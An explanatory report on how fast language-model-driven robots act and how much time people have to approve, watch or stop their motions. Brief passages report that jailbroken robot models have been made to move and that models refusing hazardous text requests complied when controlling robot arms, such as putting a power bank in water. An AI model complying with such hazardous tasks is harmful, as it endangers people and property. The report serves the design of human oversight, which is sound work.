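# Human review of actions in fast, language-model-driven robot control

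## How a language-model-driven robot acts, and how that differs from chat

A language-model-driven robot uses a large language model, or a model built from one, to turn instructions in ordinary words into physical movement. Engineers have used such models in tabletop arms, four-legged robots, wheeled machines with two arms, and humanoids. A chatbot's user reads the model's text and decides what to do with it, but a robot's motors act on the model's output without human review unless the designers add that step. The layers of software between the instruction and the motors determine where a person can step in and which mistakes that person can realistically catch.

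### From a sentence to a moving arm

The instruction "put the glass in the dishwasher" doesn't specify which glass a household robot should pick up, which rack it should use or whether the door is already open. In many current designs, a slow layer called the planner first works out these details and turns the instruction into steps or goals. The planner is usually a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe how Google's planner works out the steps, passes each one to another model for execution, follows progress on video and retries steps that fail. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* works similarly. Its planner issues goals such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", and faster layers control the footsteps.

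Each step then goes to a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motion. The term dates from RT-2, a Google model of 2023. As Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, recount, RT-2 expressed robot actions as text tokens, so that a network trained to continue sentences could also continue movements. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing VLAs, sets out a single control step. Camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state (chiefly its joint angles) go in, and an action chunk comes out: a short sequence of future motions, which the robot then carries out. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, the model is a probability distribution

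π(A_t | o_t), with A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}] and o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t],

where I_t stands for the images, ℓ_t for the instruction, q_t for the robot's state and H for the number of motions in the chunk. In Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), a robotics company's account of its own VLAs, H is 50 and a chunk covers one second.

A reviewer of such a chunk would be looking at a long list of numbers. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes household robots from the same company in which every motion is a list of 18 or 19 numbers: targets for two arms, their grippers and the torso, and a velocity for the wheeled base. One second of movement is roughly 900 numbers. Nobody can read these like a sentence, and even an engineer would have to simulate them to learn whether the glass clears the edge of the rack.

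The π0.5 model does produce something readable on the way. The network first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and only then the chunk. Black and colleagues write this as

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ),

where ℓ is the original request, ℓ̂ the predicted subtask, o the images and robot state, and a the chunk. The motion term contains ℓ̂ and no ℓ, which means that the owner's request reaches the arms only through the subtask. That is convenient for a would-be reviewer, since a few English words hold all the verbal guidance that the motion stage receives. They do not fix the motion, though. The chunk also depends on the images, and "pick up the glass" fits a gentle grip as well as a crushing one.

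Other robots produce no such phrase. Kadam and Parsa distinguish hierarchical designs, which pass on an intermediate result that people can read (a phrase, or a path drawn on the image), from dual-system designs, in which a slow model passes internal features to a fast one. Single networks such as RT-2 go from images to motion in one pass. Helix 02 is closer to the dual-system pattern. Figure describes its planner's goals in English for readers, but the planner sends the next network a series of latents, numbers that only that network can use. Anyone who wanted a person to approve these latents would have to build a way to translate them and trust that the translation was accurate.

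The last stage turns targets into joint commands. The π0.5 robots use simple controllers that push each joint harder the further it is from its target and damp its movement as it arrives. Black and colleagues added no trajectory planning or collision detection, so if a chunk sends the glass into the edge of the counter, no later stage checks for the collision. In Helix 02, a small third network issues the actuator commands and keeps the body balanced.

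All of this runs as closed-loop control, meaning the robot keeps sensing the result of its motion and adjusts its next command accordingly. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes a robot that picks up a glass with one hand, reorients it and places it in the rack with the other, within tolerances of about a centimetre. It has to recover from bad grasps and collisions along the way. Figure's account of Helix 02 adds that robots which merely replay motions planned offline fail once an object shifts. This makes human review difficult no matter how fast the reviewer reads, because when the owner approves "put the glass in the dishwasher", most of the movement has not yet been determined and the owner can approve only the goal.

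The loops are nested, and each has its own control rate, the number of times a second it issues a new output, measured in hertz (Hz). Rates increase toward the motors, from around 1 Hz in some planners to 1,000 Hz in the lowest layer of Helix 02. Robots running Physical Intelligence's earlier models finished one chunk, then stood still while the network computed the next. The company found that these pauses slowed the robot and disturbed its motion, so its newer method computes the next chunk while the current one is still running. Work on smoother motion is therefore removing pauses that, though short, were a natural place for a check, because the robot was at rest with a finished proposal.

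One recent way of driving robots is far slower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, choose every motion target, with no lower-level VLA. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, describe a similar loop in which the model observes, acts, receives feedback, corrects, and finally checks whether the task is complete. Only one of the model's five software tools, Act, changes the physical state, so a check before each call to Act would cover every motion. The model's slowness would also leave time for that check. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the median request to the model took 24.84 seconds on a real robot. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, needed 250 model calls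 averaging 39.86 seconds for a 30-second run in simulation, and paused the simulated physics during each call.

There is no such pause in a kitchen, and developers treat the delay as a defect to remove, so planning human review around it would be unwise. Review is still needed. Zhang and colleagues halted their real-robot tests after the model's unsafe actions damaged hardware, though nobody was hurt. How much a person could inspect is partly a design choice. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of robots at several levels of abstraction, starting from direct motor commands, and each level would give a reviewer a different kind of proposal to inspect.

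### What changes when nobody has to read the output

A chatbot's answer does nothing until someone acts on it, so a person has a chance to notice a mistake, such as bad advice about washing crystal, before it causes harm. The review window is the time between when a person can inspect a proposed action and when that action takes effect. In chat, the window lasts as long as the reader likes. For a motor command, it ends when the command reaches the motor, and some of the resulting harm, such as a shattered glass or a burned hand, cannot be undone.

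Physical Intelligence also notes that a slow language model annoys its user, while a slow robot may spill hot coffee in someone's lap, because the world keeps moving while the model computes. Waiting for a person to review an action causes the same problem. A paragraph of text is still as good after a ten-minute wait, but an action chunk computed from a five-second-old camera image is based on where the glass, or a child's hand, was five seconds ago.

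The contrast makes chat look better than it is, however, because people do not always read carefully. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators whose job was to approve it became significantly less accurate, an effect known as automation bias. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) makes the general point that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

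Like robots, software agents (language models with tools for running code or sending messages) act before anyone reads their output. If an agent asks about an irreversible step only after taking it, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control. The important distinction is between output that waits for a reader and output that takes effect by itself, as it does in robots and a good deal of office software. But waiting is harder for robots. An agent about to delete a file can usually pause for an hour with no harm beyond the delay, which is rarely true of a robot moving a wet glass to a rack.

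A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Jailbreaking a chatbot produces forbidden text, which someone must still read, believe and act on before it has a physical effect. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a shift from text to action, in which an attacker who jailbreaks a robot's model can make the robot move. The survey notes that this is harder in one respect, because the output must also be a valid series of commands that the particular robot can execute. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that attackers have managed this on several robot systems through the language interface alone.

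Models also seem less likely to refuse hazardous requests when they control a robot, which weakens the other safeguard that chat users rely on. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five hazardous tasks, given first as text requests and then as instructions to a two-armed robot, with little or no adversarial wording. The models refused 73% of the text requests and between 18% and 25% of the tasks when they controlled a simulated robot. One task was to put a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The models declined to give a text plan for this in 68 of 70 samples, but never declined when they controlled the arms and had the same list of objects. On the physical robot, six models that commanded gripper positions refused 18% of 612 trials. The study used only five tasks with one wording each, so the percentages may differ considerably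 for other tasks, but a drop this large in both simulation and hardware is hard to attribute to chance.

### Four places for a person

"Human in the loop" can mean several different jobs. For a robot, it helps to sort them by when the person acts, which can be before the motion, during it (by watching or steering), or after it ends.

An approval gate is a point where the robot must wait for a person's approval before continuing. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the mechanism for software agents: the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Designers can set these points in advance or let the planner decide when to ask. Hansen and Xu mention a safety benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a planner asks a human for clarification. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes Anthropic's trial of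 its Claude model on a robot dog. The trial seems to have partly used approval gates, since Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* reports that a researcher approved commands and the transitions between tasks.

A person at an approval gate can stop only the errors they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, and a sensible plan for the glass does not show how hard the robot will grip it. Gates also slow the robot down, though perhaps less than it first appears. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding back only the actions that depend on the pending decision. Under that rule, a robot waiting for permission to start the dishwasher could keep wiping the counter.

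In real-time oversight, the robot acts without prior approval while a person watches and can stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines this as continuous monitoring with the ability to halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs, and gives the example of a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient. The report doesn't change while the radiologist reads it, but a person watching a robot has only the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the damage to intervene. Stopping the robot can also be dangerous. A humanoid needs constant corrections to stay upright, so if it loses power mid-step, it falls with whatever it is carrying.

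A person can also correct the robot while it is moving and let it continue. Kadam and Parsa describe Hi Robot, a system whose planner accepts spoken-style corrections during a task and converts them into new subtasks. For example, "Not that glass" changes the next step without ending the task. When Black and colleagues collected training data for π0.5, expert users replaced the planner and chose subtasks one after another in real time, while the learned lower layer controlled the robot's movements. People can evidently keep pace with that layer, at least for household chores. To correct the movements themselves, a person has to take over the controls. Stopping, correcting and taking over all count as interventions because the robot is already acting when the person steps in.

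**Reviewing afterwards.** The reviewer reads logs or watches recordings once the task is over, without time pressure but unable to change what has already happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found developers doing this with software agents, checking the output and prompting again to repair mistakes, which is usually possible with code. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dilemma between this kind of review and more immediate kinds: stepping in on every action destroys the autonomy people deploy such systems for, while looking for patterns across many actions comes too late for harms that become recognisable only in hindsight. In the kitchen, developers may learn from the log why the glass broke and change the grip or the training data to prevent further breakages.

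## Measured speeds of current robot control systems

The time a person has to step in depends on how fast each layer of the robot's software runs. Robot companies publish some of these speeds in launch posts, usually without saying how they measured them, and omit others. Researchers have timed a few models in more detail, especially Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successors.

### Figure's two Helix systems

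Helix 02 has three layers, which Figure calls System 2, System 1 and System 0. System 2, the planner, interprets the scene and the instruction and produces latent goals. Figure describes it as slow but gives no rate. System 1 receives images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the state of every joint. It outputs targets for the whole body, from the legs to individual fingers, at 200 Hz. System 0 turns those targets into actuator commands at 1,000 Hz.

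System 0 is a small network of 10 million parameters, which Figure trained in simulation using more than 1,000 hours of human movement. It receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base, but no camera images. These inputs are enough to keep the robot on its feet, but not to distinguish a hand closing on a glass from one closing on someone's fingers. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, which an engineer could have read at any pace before the robot moved. There is no comparable way to read a network's parameters.

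In Figure's demonstration, the robot empties a dishwasher, carries the dishes across a kitchen, stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the machine and starts it. The run takes four minutes without human intervention. Figure counts 61 actions in it, or about one every four seconds, and System 1 issues nearly 800 sets of joint targets for each action, on average. The action count is more useful than the joint-target count for deciding where a person could approve or reject what the robot does. However, it comes from a single filmed run, and Figure reports no success rate.

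The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Helix* reports that its planner, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, runs at 7 to 9 Hz. The planner condenses the scene and the instruction into a single latent vector (a list of numbers) and writes it to shared memory. A second network, with 80 million parameters, reads that vector and controls 35 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) at 200 Hz. The two networks run on separate chips inside the robot. The faster network uses whichever vector is in memory without waiting for the planner, so each vector is used for roughly 25 outputs.

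If an approval gate only held back the next goal until a person approved it, the fast network would keep driving the robot toward the old goal. A gate in such a system therefore needs its own way to bring the robot to a safe halt.

### Google, Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA

Google splits the work differently. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLA that can move an entire humanoid, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. The planner handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and it can call the VLA or a robot's navigation software as a tool. Hansen and Xu add that the planner works out the next step while the robot is still moving, which removes the pauses between steps.

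Google's two posts do not report how often the planner issues a step, or how often either VLA produces new motions or motor commands. The only relevant timing figure comes from a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The planner was off by 0.96 seconds on average. This suggests that a planner's judgement of when a step has ended can be wrong by about a second, though the test did not measure reaction time.

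Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* paper (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model with about 5 billion parameters that outputs motion targets in chunks of 50. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer chunk. Most of the company's robots move to a new target 50 times a second, so a new chunk arrives every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. On the UR5e, a heavier arm that runs at 20 Hz, the interval is 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. Even on the 50 Hz robots, the model takes account of new camera images only two or three times a second.

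Two slower processes guide this VLA. A high-level model, or a person, supplies a short subtask in words. An image generator then draws subgoal images, which show how the scene should look from the robot's cameras a few seconds later. It draws new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. Both processes run in the background, and the VLA uses the latest text and images.

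According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 also has a large, slow network for planning and a small, fast one for motion. NVIDIA researchers have published a detailed account of VLA speeds, though their example is π0. It helps explain why the large networks are slower than the arms they direct.

### Why the large model is slower than the arm

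Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculate the time for each operation in a network as

T = max(F / P, B / M),

where F is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number the chip can do per second, B the number of bytes it must move and M the speed of its memory. The chip has to finish both the arithmetic and the reading, so the slower of the two sets the time. A larger model has more parameters to read and more arithmetic to do with them.

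Jiang and colleagues put the time for one run of π0, including vision and language, at 53 milliseconds (ms), or 19 Hz, on the Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA chip small enough to sit inside a robot. Their figures are 32 Hz on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and 314 Hz on a B100, a data-centre chip. On the Thor, the part of π0 that produces motions takes 26 ms, most of it spent reading parameters from memory. This part has 300 million parameters at two bytes each, or 0.6 gigabytes, and the Thor reads 270 gigabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 2.2 ms. π0 refines random noise into motions over ten passes and reads the parameters on each one, which takes 22 ms in total.

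Larger versions of the model would run more slowly on the same hardware. A version with 9 billion parameters would run at 3.9 Hz on the Jetson Thor, and one with 17 billion at 2.1 Hz. A version with 81 billion would fit only on the B100, where it would run at 9.6 Hz. These speeds are calculated upper limits. When Jiang and colleagues tested their predictions on a real RTX 4090, a well-optimised program reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

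An arm that runs at 50 Hz needs a new target every 20 ms. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls it "practically unattainable" for a model to finish running between two targets. That seems right for computers that fit inside a robot, but it is too strong as a general rule. The calculated time for π0 on a B100 GPU is about 3 ms, so a robot wired to such a chip could receive the model's output within the 20 ms.

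With action chunks, one slow computation produces many motions. In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk, which avoids the pauses of Physical Intelligence's earlier robots. Each new chunk is then based on images taken before its computation began.

*TIDAL* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the time during which a robot cannot respond to changes its "execution blind spot". It reports that the usual cycle of computing and moving takes about 400 ms, and it cuts this to about 110 ms, or 9 Hz. The software runs the large vision-language network once, stores the result, and reruns only the motion part with fresh readings from the joints and a small motion detector. The robot did about 2.5 times as well at intercepting moving targets and slightly worse on stationary ones. The gain supports the method's premise that a goal stays valid for much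 longer than the physical details of reaching it.

### Real-time chunking, step by step

With asynchronous execution, two action chunks computed at different moments may not fit together. The old chunk might carry a glass over a tap and the new one under it. Switching halfway would jerk the arm, and averaging the two paths could drive the glass into the tap. Real-time chunking, which Black, Galliker and Levine developed at Physical Intelligence, computes a new chunk that continues the old one.

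The method measures delay in control steps, d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋, where δ is the time the model takes and Δt is the time between two motion targets. Suppose a chunk has 16 motions and the delay is four steps.

1. The robot carries out the first five motions of its current chunk. A background process then takes the latest camera images and starts to compute a new chunk.
2. The software estimates how long this will take from recent delays, and uses the longest of them to be safe. Here it expects four steps.
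3. The robot will make the next four motions of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The software therefore holds the first four places of the new chunk fixed at those values.
4. The model fills in the other twelve places. Seven of them overlap with what remains of the old chunk, and the software pulls them towards the old values, strongly at first and then less and less. The last five are entirely new.
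5. As soon as the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the fifth motion, and the cycle begins again.

The pull works during the refinement from noise to motions. At each pass, the software compares the emerging chunk with the old one and corrects the difference according to a weight W for each place i:

W_i = 1 for i < d,
W_i = c_i (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s,
W_i = 0 for i ≥ H − s,

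with c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1). H is the length of the chunk and s the number of motions made since the last computation started. In the example, the weights in the overlapping stretch fall from 0.71 to 0.01. The technique comes from image repair, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest.

With this method, π0.5 took 97 ms per chunk, against 76 ms without it. Physical Intelligence measured a total delay of 139 ms on a mobile robot: 97 ms for the model, 21 ms for the network link, 11 ms for resizing images and about 10 ms for everything else. The total on a stationary robot was 108 ms.

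Black and colleagues then added 100 or 200 ms of artificial delay and compared methods in 480 trials on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. Robots using real-time chunking lost no speed or accuracy. Robots that stopped between chunks slowed down in proportion to the delay. With either added delay, robots that averaged overlapping chunks shook so violently that they triggered their protective stops.

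The last step matters most to a reviewer because a finished chunk takes effect as soon as it is ready. Physical Intelligence wants the 200 ms tolerance for delay for larger models and distant servers, but a designer could use that time for an automatic check, although a human reader could do little with it.

Other tests found less tolerance for delay. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four asynchronous methods in simulation, with delays of up to 20 control steps (400 ms at 50 Hz). On a set of arm tasks, the success rate of a model that simply switched chunks fell from about 61% to between 10% and 12%. Real-time chunking fell from about 75% to 20%. A small extra network that corrects every motion using the latest images did best at long delays, with about 58% success at 20 steps. Agouzoul used a smaller model than π0.5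 and let it run through all 50 motions of each chunk, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that every robot can tolerate a delay of a third of a second.

### 30 Hz for images and 480 Hz on paper

Better programming also makes models run faster. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports running π0 with two camera views in 27.3 ms on a single RTX 4090, compared with 106.5 ms for a plain implementation. Much of the speedup came from recording the series of graphics card operations once and replaying it, so the main processor no longer had to launch each one. At that speed, the model can process every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera.

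Ma and colleagues tested the system with a falling pen. One gripper dropped the pen, and a second gripper about 30 cm below had to close roughly 200 ms later to catch it. The robot caught the pen all ten times, reacting about as fast as a person. Ma and colleagues concede that a far simpler network could have learned the task, so the test is only weak evidence of skill, though it does demonstrate speed.

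Their figure of 480 Hz has a weaker basis. They ran the vision and language part of π0 once and its motion part 16 times, at the same time on one graphics card, and all the runs finished within the time of one camera frame. At 30 frames a second, that makes 480 runs of the motion part each second. To use this for control, the motion part would have to receive force sensor readings at that rate, and they only sketch how to build such a system.

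Ma and colleagues also distinguish between the spacing of a robot's targets and its reaction speed. Any program can raise the advertised rate by adding points between two targets, but a faster reaction requires new sensor readings to reach the output. Figure describes its 200 Hz layer as closed-loop control, but ordinary colour cameras deliver only 24 to 60 images a second. Unless Figure's cameras are unusually fast, several outputs in a row must rely on the same image.

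### What a reviewer would see at each layer

| System | Layer | Output | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 | System 2 (planner) | Latent goals | Not stated | Figure |
| Helix 02 | System 1 | Joint targets for the whole body | 200 Hz | Figure |
| Helix 02 | System 0 | Actuator commands | 1,000 Hz | Figure |
| Helix | System 2 (planner) | One latent vector | 7–9 Hz | Figure |
| Helix | System 1 | Upper-body targets | 200 Hz | Figure |
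| Gemini Robotics 2 | ER 2 (planner) | Steps, as calls to tools | Not stated | Hansen and Xu |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | VLAs | Motor control | Not stated | Parada |
| π0.7 | High-level model or person | Subtask in words | When the subtask changes | Ai and colleagues |
| π0.7 | Image generator | Subgoal images | At each new subtask, or after 4 s | *π0.7* |
| π0.7 | VLA | Chunk of 50 motions | 2–3.3 Hz on most robots | Worked out from *π0.7* |
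| π0.7 | Motion targets | Joint or hand positions | 50 Hz (UR5e: 20 Hz) | *π0.7* |
| TIDAL | Motion part | Chunk of 16 motions, 4 used | About 9 Hz | Sun and colleagues |
| π0 on a Jetson Thor | Whole VLA | Chunk of 50 motions | 19 Hz (calculated) | Jiang and colleagues |
| π0 on an RTX 4090 | Whole VLA | Chunk of 63 motions | 30 Hz | Ma and colleagues |
| π0 on an RTX 4090 | Motion part | Updated motions | 480 Hz (timing test only) | Ma and colleagues |

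The top layer of π0.7 produces instructions that a person can read without training, such as "Open the fridge door." Each instruction stays valid while the robot works on that subtask, often for several seconds. ER 2's tool calls should be nearly as easy to follow when they contain an instruction in words. Neither the instructions nor the tool calls specify how the robot will grip the handle.

Subgoal images fill part of that gap. A picture of the gripper closed around the handle shows a mistake that would not be clear from the sentence, and people take in pictures quickly. Of all the outputs in the table, these images seem the most promising for human review. But each lasts at most four seconds, and the arm does not pause while someone looks at it. The picture shows where the hand should end up but not the path or the force, so the glass could still hit the tap on the way.

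People cannot read a latent vector. In the first Helix, the vector lasts about an eighth of a second before the planner overwrites it, and in Helix 02 its lifetime is unknown. Along with the motions, the first Helix's fast network produced one number that developers could read, an estimate of how much of the task was complete. A supervisor could use it to follow the robot's progress, but it would rise just as steadily if the robot were doing the wrong task well.

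An action chunk is a table of joint angles or hand positions. Software could draw it as a path over the camera image so a reviewer could judge whether the path looked sensible, but in π0.7 a newer chunk replaces it after half a second or less on most robots. Single joint targets at 200 Hz last 5 ms, and actuator commands at 1,000 Hz last 1 ms. Both are hard to interpret without information about the robot's posture and load. A person can only set limits on these targets and commands in advance.

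TIDAL and both versions of Helix pass stored numbers between layers instead of a readable plan. In π0.7, the text subtask is optional. During training, Ai and colleagues left it out of 30% of the examples that had subgoal images, because an image can often replace the text. A developer who wants people to review subtasks therefore has to make sure that the robot uses them.

### What the published rates leave out

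A control rate is how often a layer produces an output, but the robot usually takes much longer than one cycle to respond to an event. In the pen test, the model accounted for only 27 of the 200 ms. The camera added about two frames, or 67 ms, and the gripper needed up to 60 ms to close. Ma and colleagues measured delays of more than 100 ms in RealSense cameras, which are common in robotics research.

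Network delay varies the most. The first Helix runs entirely on the robot, and Google offers its on-device VLA for places without a reliable connection. Other companies are moving the computation further from the robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that runs models in the cloud for other firms' robots. Most of the early projects it presents, from Japan to Switzerland, ran their models in the cloud, and some had connection problems. The company does not report the network delays for these projects.

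Asynchronous execution can raise a robot's control rate over a slow connection without shortening its reaction time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that π0 on a distant server, reached over a 4G mobile link, would take 273 ms to respond. A robot that waited for each response would get fewer than four a second. If it sent new images without waiting, it could receive about 50 a second, but each response would still be 273 ms out of date, rather than the 20 ms that a rate of 50 Hz might suggest.

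None of these figures includes time for an independent check. Jiang and colleagues' formula adds computation and data transfer times, and Physical Intelligence's breakdown of its 139 ms has no entry for a safety test or human review. Some protection exists outside the models, such as the protective stops in the real-time chunking trials. Those stops reacted to violent shaking, which would not occur if a robot smoothly lowered a glass onto someone's hand.

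## Calculations of how much time a human reviewer would have

Figure's dishwasher run, with 61 actions in 240 seconds and 200 sets of joint targets a second, provides enough data to estimate how much time human approval would take. The calculations below assume how long a person needs for each check, and those assumptions are usually optimistic.

### Approving a four-minute task

At 200 Hz, a 240-second run produces 48,000 sets of joint targets. A person would need more than 13 hours to review them at one second each, and one second is far too short to judge targets for a whole body. Approving each of the 61 actions is more realistic. If each approval takes five seconds, review adds 305 seconds, so the task takes a little over nine minutes instead of four.

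| What the person approves | Approvals | Assumed time for each | Added time | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator commands (1,000 Hz) | 240,000 | 1 s | 66 h 40 min | 66 h 44 min |
| Sets of joint targets (200 Hz) | 48,000 | 1 s | 13 h 20 min | 13 h 24 min |
| Every action | 61 | 5 s | 5 min 5 s | 9 min 5 s |
| A written list of all the actions | 1 | 1 min | 1 min | 5 min |
| The goal, in one sentence | 1 | 5 s | 5 s | 4 min 5 s |

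The one-minute figure assumes four words per action and a reading speed of 240 words a minute. Any advance list of the robot's actions would be provisional, because the robot works out some of them as it goes.

The owner would spend more than half of the nine minutes answering prompts, and could probably have emptied the dishwasher by hand instead. Nine minutes may still be acceptable during a robot's first week in a kitchen.

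### When requests arrive faster than answers

The table assumes that the robot stands still during each review. If it keeps working, its requests form a queue. A reviewer can keep up only if

λ · s < 1,

where λ is the number of requests per second and s the average number of seconds each review takes. For the dishwasher run, λ is 61/240, or 0.254, and s is 5, so the product is 1.27. When the robot finishes, the reviewer has answered 48 requests and still has 13 to go. The last verdict comes 65 seconds after the robot has started the machine. To break even, the reviewer would have to decide every 3.9 seconds without a break.

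A product slightly below one still means long waits. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling software agents, applies a standard queueing formula to human approvals. For a single reviewer it reduces to

W = λs / (1/s − λ),

where W is the average wait before a review begins. With three-second reviews, the product λs is 0.76 and the average wait is 9.6 seconds, long enough for the robot to start two more actions. With two-second reviews the wait falls to about two seconds. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random moments and that review times vary widely. One robot's actions arrive more evenly, so its real waits would probably be shorter.

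Besanson compares the wait for approval with an action's reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo it without growing cost. An approval that takes longer than this is useless even if the queue is stable. In his worked example, the software holds a purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if nobody answers. The window for a robot can be much shorter. A glass that slips from a gripper 90 cm above the floor lands in about 0.43 seconds, so a reviewer has to decide before the robot lifts the glass, or at the latest while the robot holds it securely.

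When requests exceed a reviewer's capacity, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. A household with one owner and one robot can do little except slow the robot down or have it ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), each robot decides whether to join the operator's queue or risk handling the difficulty alone. This keeps the queue short, but the robot deciding whether to ask may have misjudged the situation.

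### Delay inside a feedback loop

Delay also makes a robot's movements worse, because every correction responds to an error that the sensors detected a moment earlier. Suppose a hand is a distance x to one side of a plate, and moves back at a speed proportional to the error it measured T seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T).

Here k sets how strongly the hand corrects. If the delay T is short, the hand settles over the plate. If T is long, the hand moves past the plate because the loop is still acting on the old error, and the next correction overshoots in the other direction. In this textbook model, the swings grow without limit once kT exceeds π/2 (about 1.57). With a delay of 0.1 seconds, k can be almost 16 per second. One second of human review inside the loop means k must stay below 1.6 per second, so the robot can correct only about a tenth as strongly.

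*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter delays in simulation. An arm controlled by π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 cm a second. It succeeded in 71.5% of attempts with no delay and in 40.5% with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Delay had less effect on picking up a moving bowl, where the success rate fell from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target was almost still, even a delay of 200 milliseconds changed the results by only a few percentage points.

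Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to the robot acting on an old picture and standing idle while the model computes. The first effect limits how long a human approval can stay valid. The bowl had to land within a zone of about 3 cm around the plate's centre. At 10 cm a second, the plate covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. The target position would stay usable through a five-second review only if the plate moved at less than 0.6 cm a second.

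Their data also allow a rough estimate of what human review would do. Wen and colleagues found that a delayed robot performs at target speed v about as well as an undelayed robot at speed m · v, with

m = 1 + a · (S − S₀)/S₀ + b · I/H.

S is the average age of the images that the robot acts on, S₀ is their average age when there is no delay, I is the number of control steps the robot stands idle, and H is the number of motions it makes between updates. For π0.5 placing the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. The arm makes 20 motions a second and updates after every five, so H is 5. If a person examined each update for one second, S would rise from 2 steps to 22 and I would be 20, giving m ≈ 5.6. A plate drifting at 2 cm a second would then be as hard to hit as one moving at 11 cm a second without review. A one-second delay is well beyond the 250 milliseconds that Wen and colleagues tested, so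 the result is only a rough indication of scale.

*DynamicVLA* (2026) discards any motion whose intended time passed while the model was computing. Under the same rule, human approval of action chunks would achieve nothing, because a π0.7 chunk on a 50 Hz robot covers one second of motion and all of it would be discarded after a one-second review.

Prediction can partly solve this problem. *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the robot's body will be when the next chunk of actions starts, by adding the motions already under way to its present position. An approval screen could show that future posture, but not the future position of other moving things, such as a child's hand.

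*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes a conservative rule for such uncertainty, under which the software lets an action proceed only if it is safe in every state the world might plausibly be in. An older camera image leaves more states to consider, so the software should refuse more readily. Applied to human review, the rule would require a second, automatic check after the person approves the action. If the glass had moved too far, the robot would have to ask again, which would take another five seconds.

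### Move-and-wait and supervisory control

Engineers faced a similar delay in the 1960s, when they began planning to operate mechanical arms in space from Earth. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) gives the round-trip time for a signal to the Moon, through relay satellites, as five to six seconds, which is about as long as the assumed review of one dishwasher action.

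Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a short movement without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy kept the arm from overshooting, because the operator never corrected an error that no longer existed. It also made the duration of a task predictable. To a first approximation,

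T = T₀ + N · d,

where T₀ is the time without delay, N the number of waits and d the length of each. The 305 seconds of review in the dishwasher example come from the same sum, with a person's thinking time in place of the signal's travel time.

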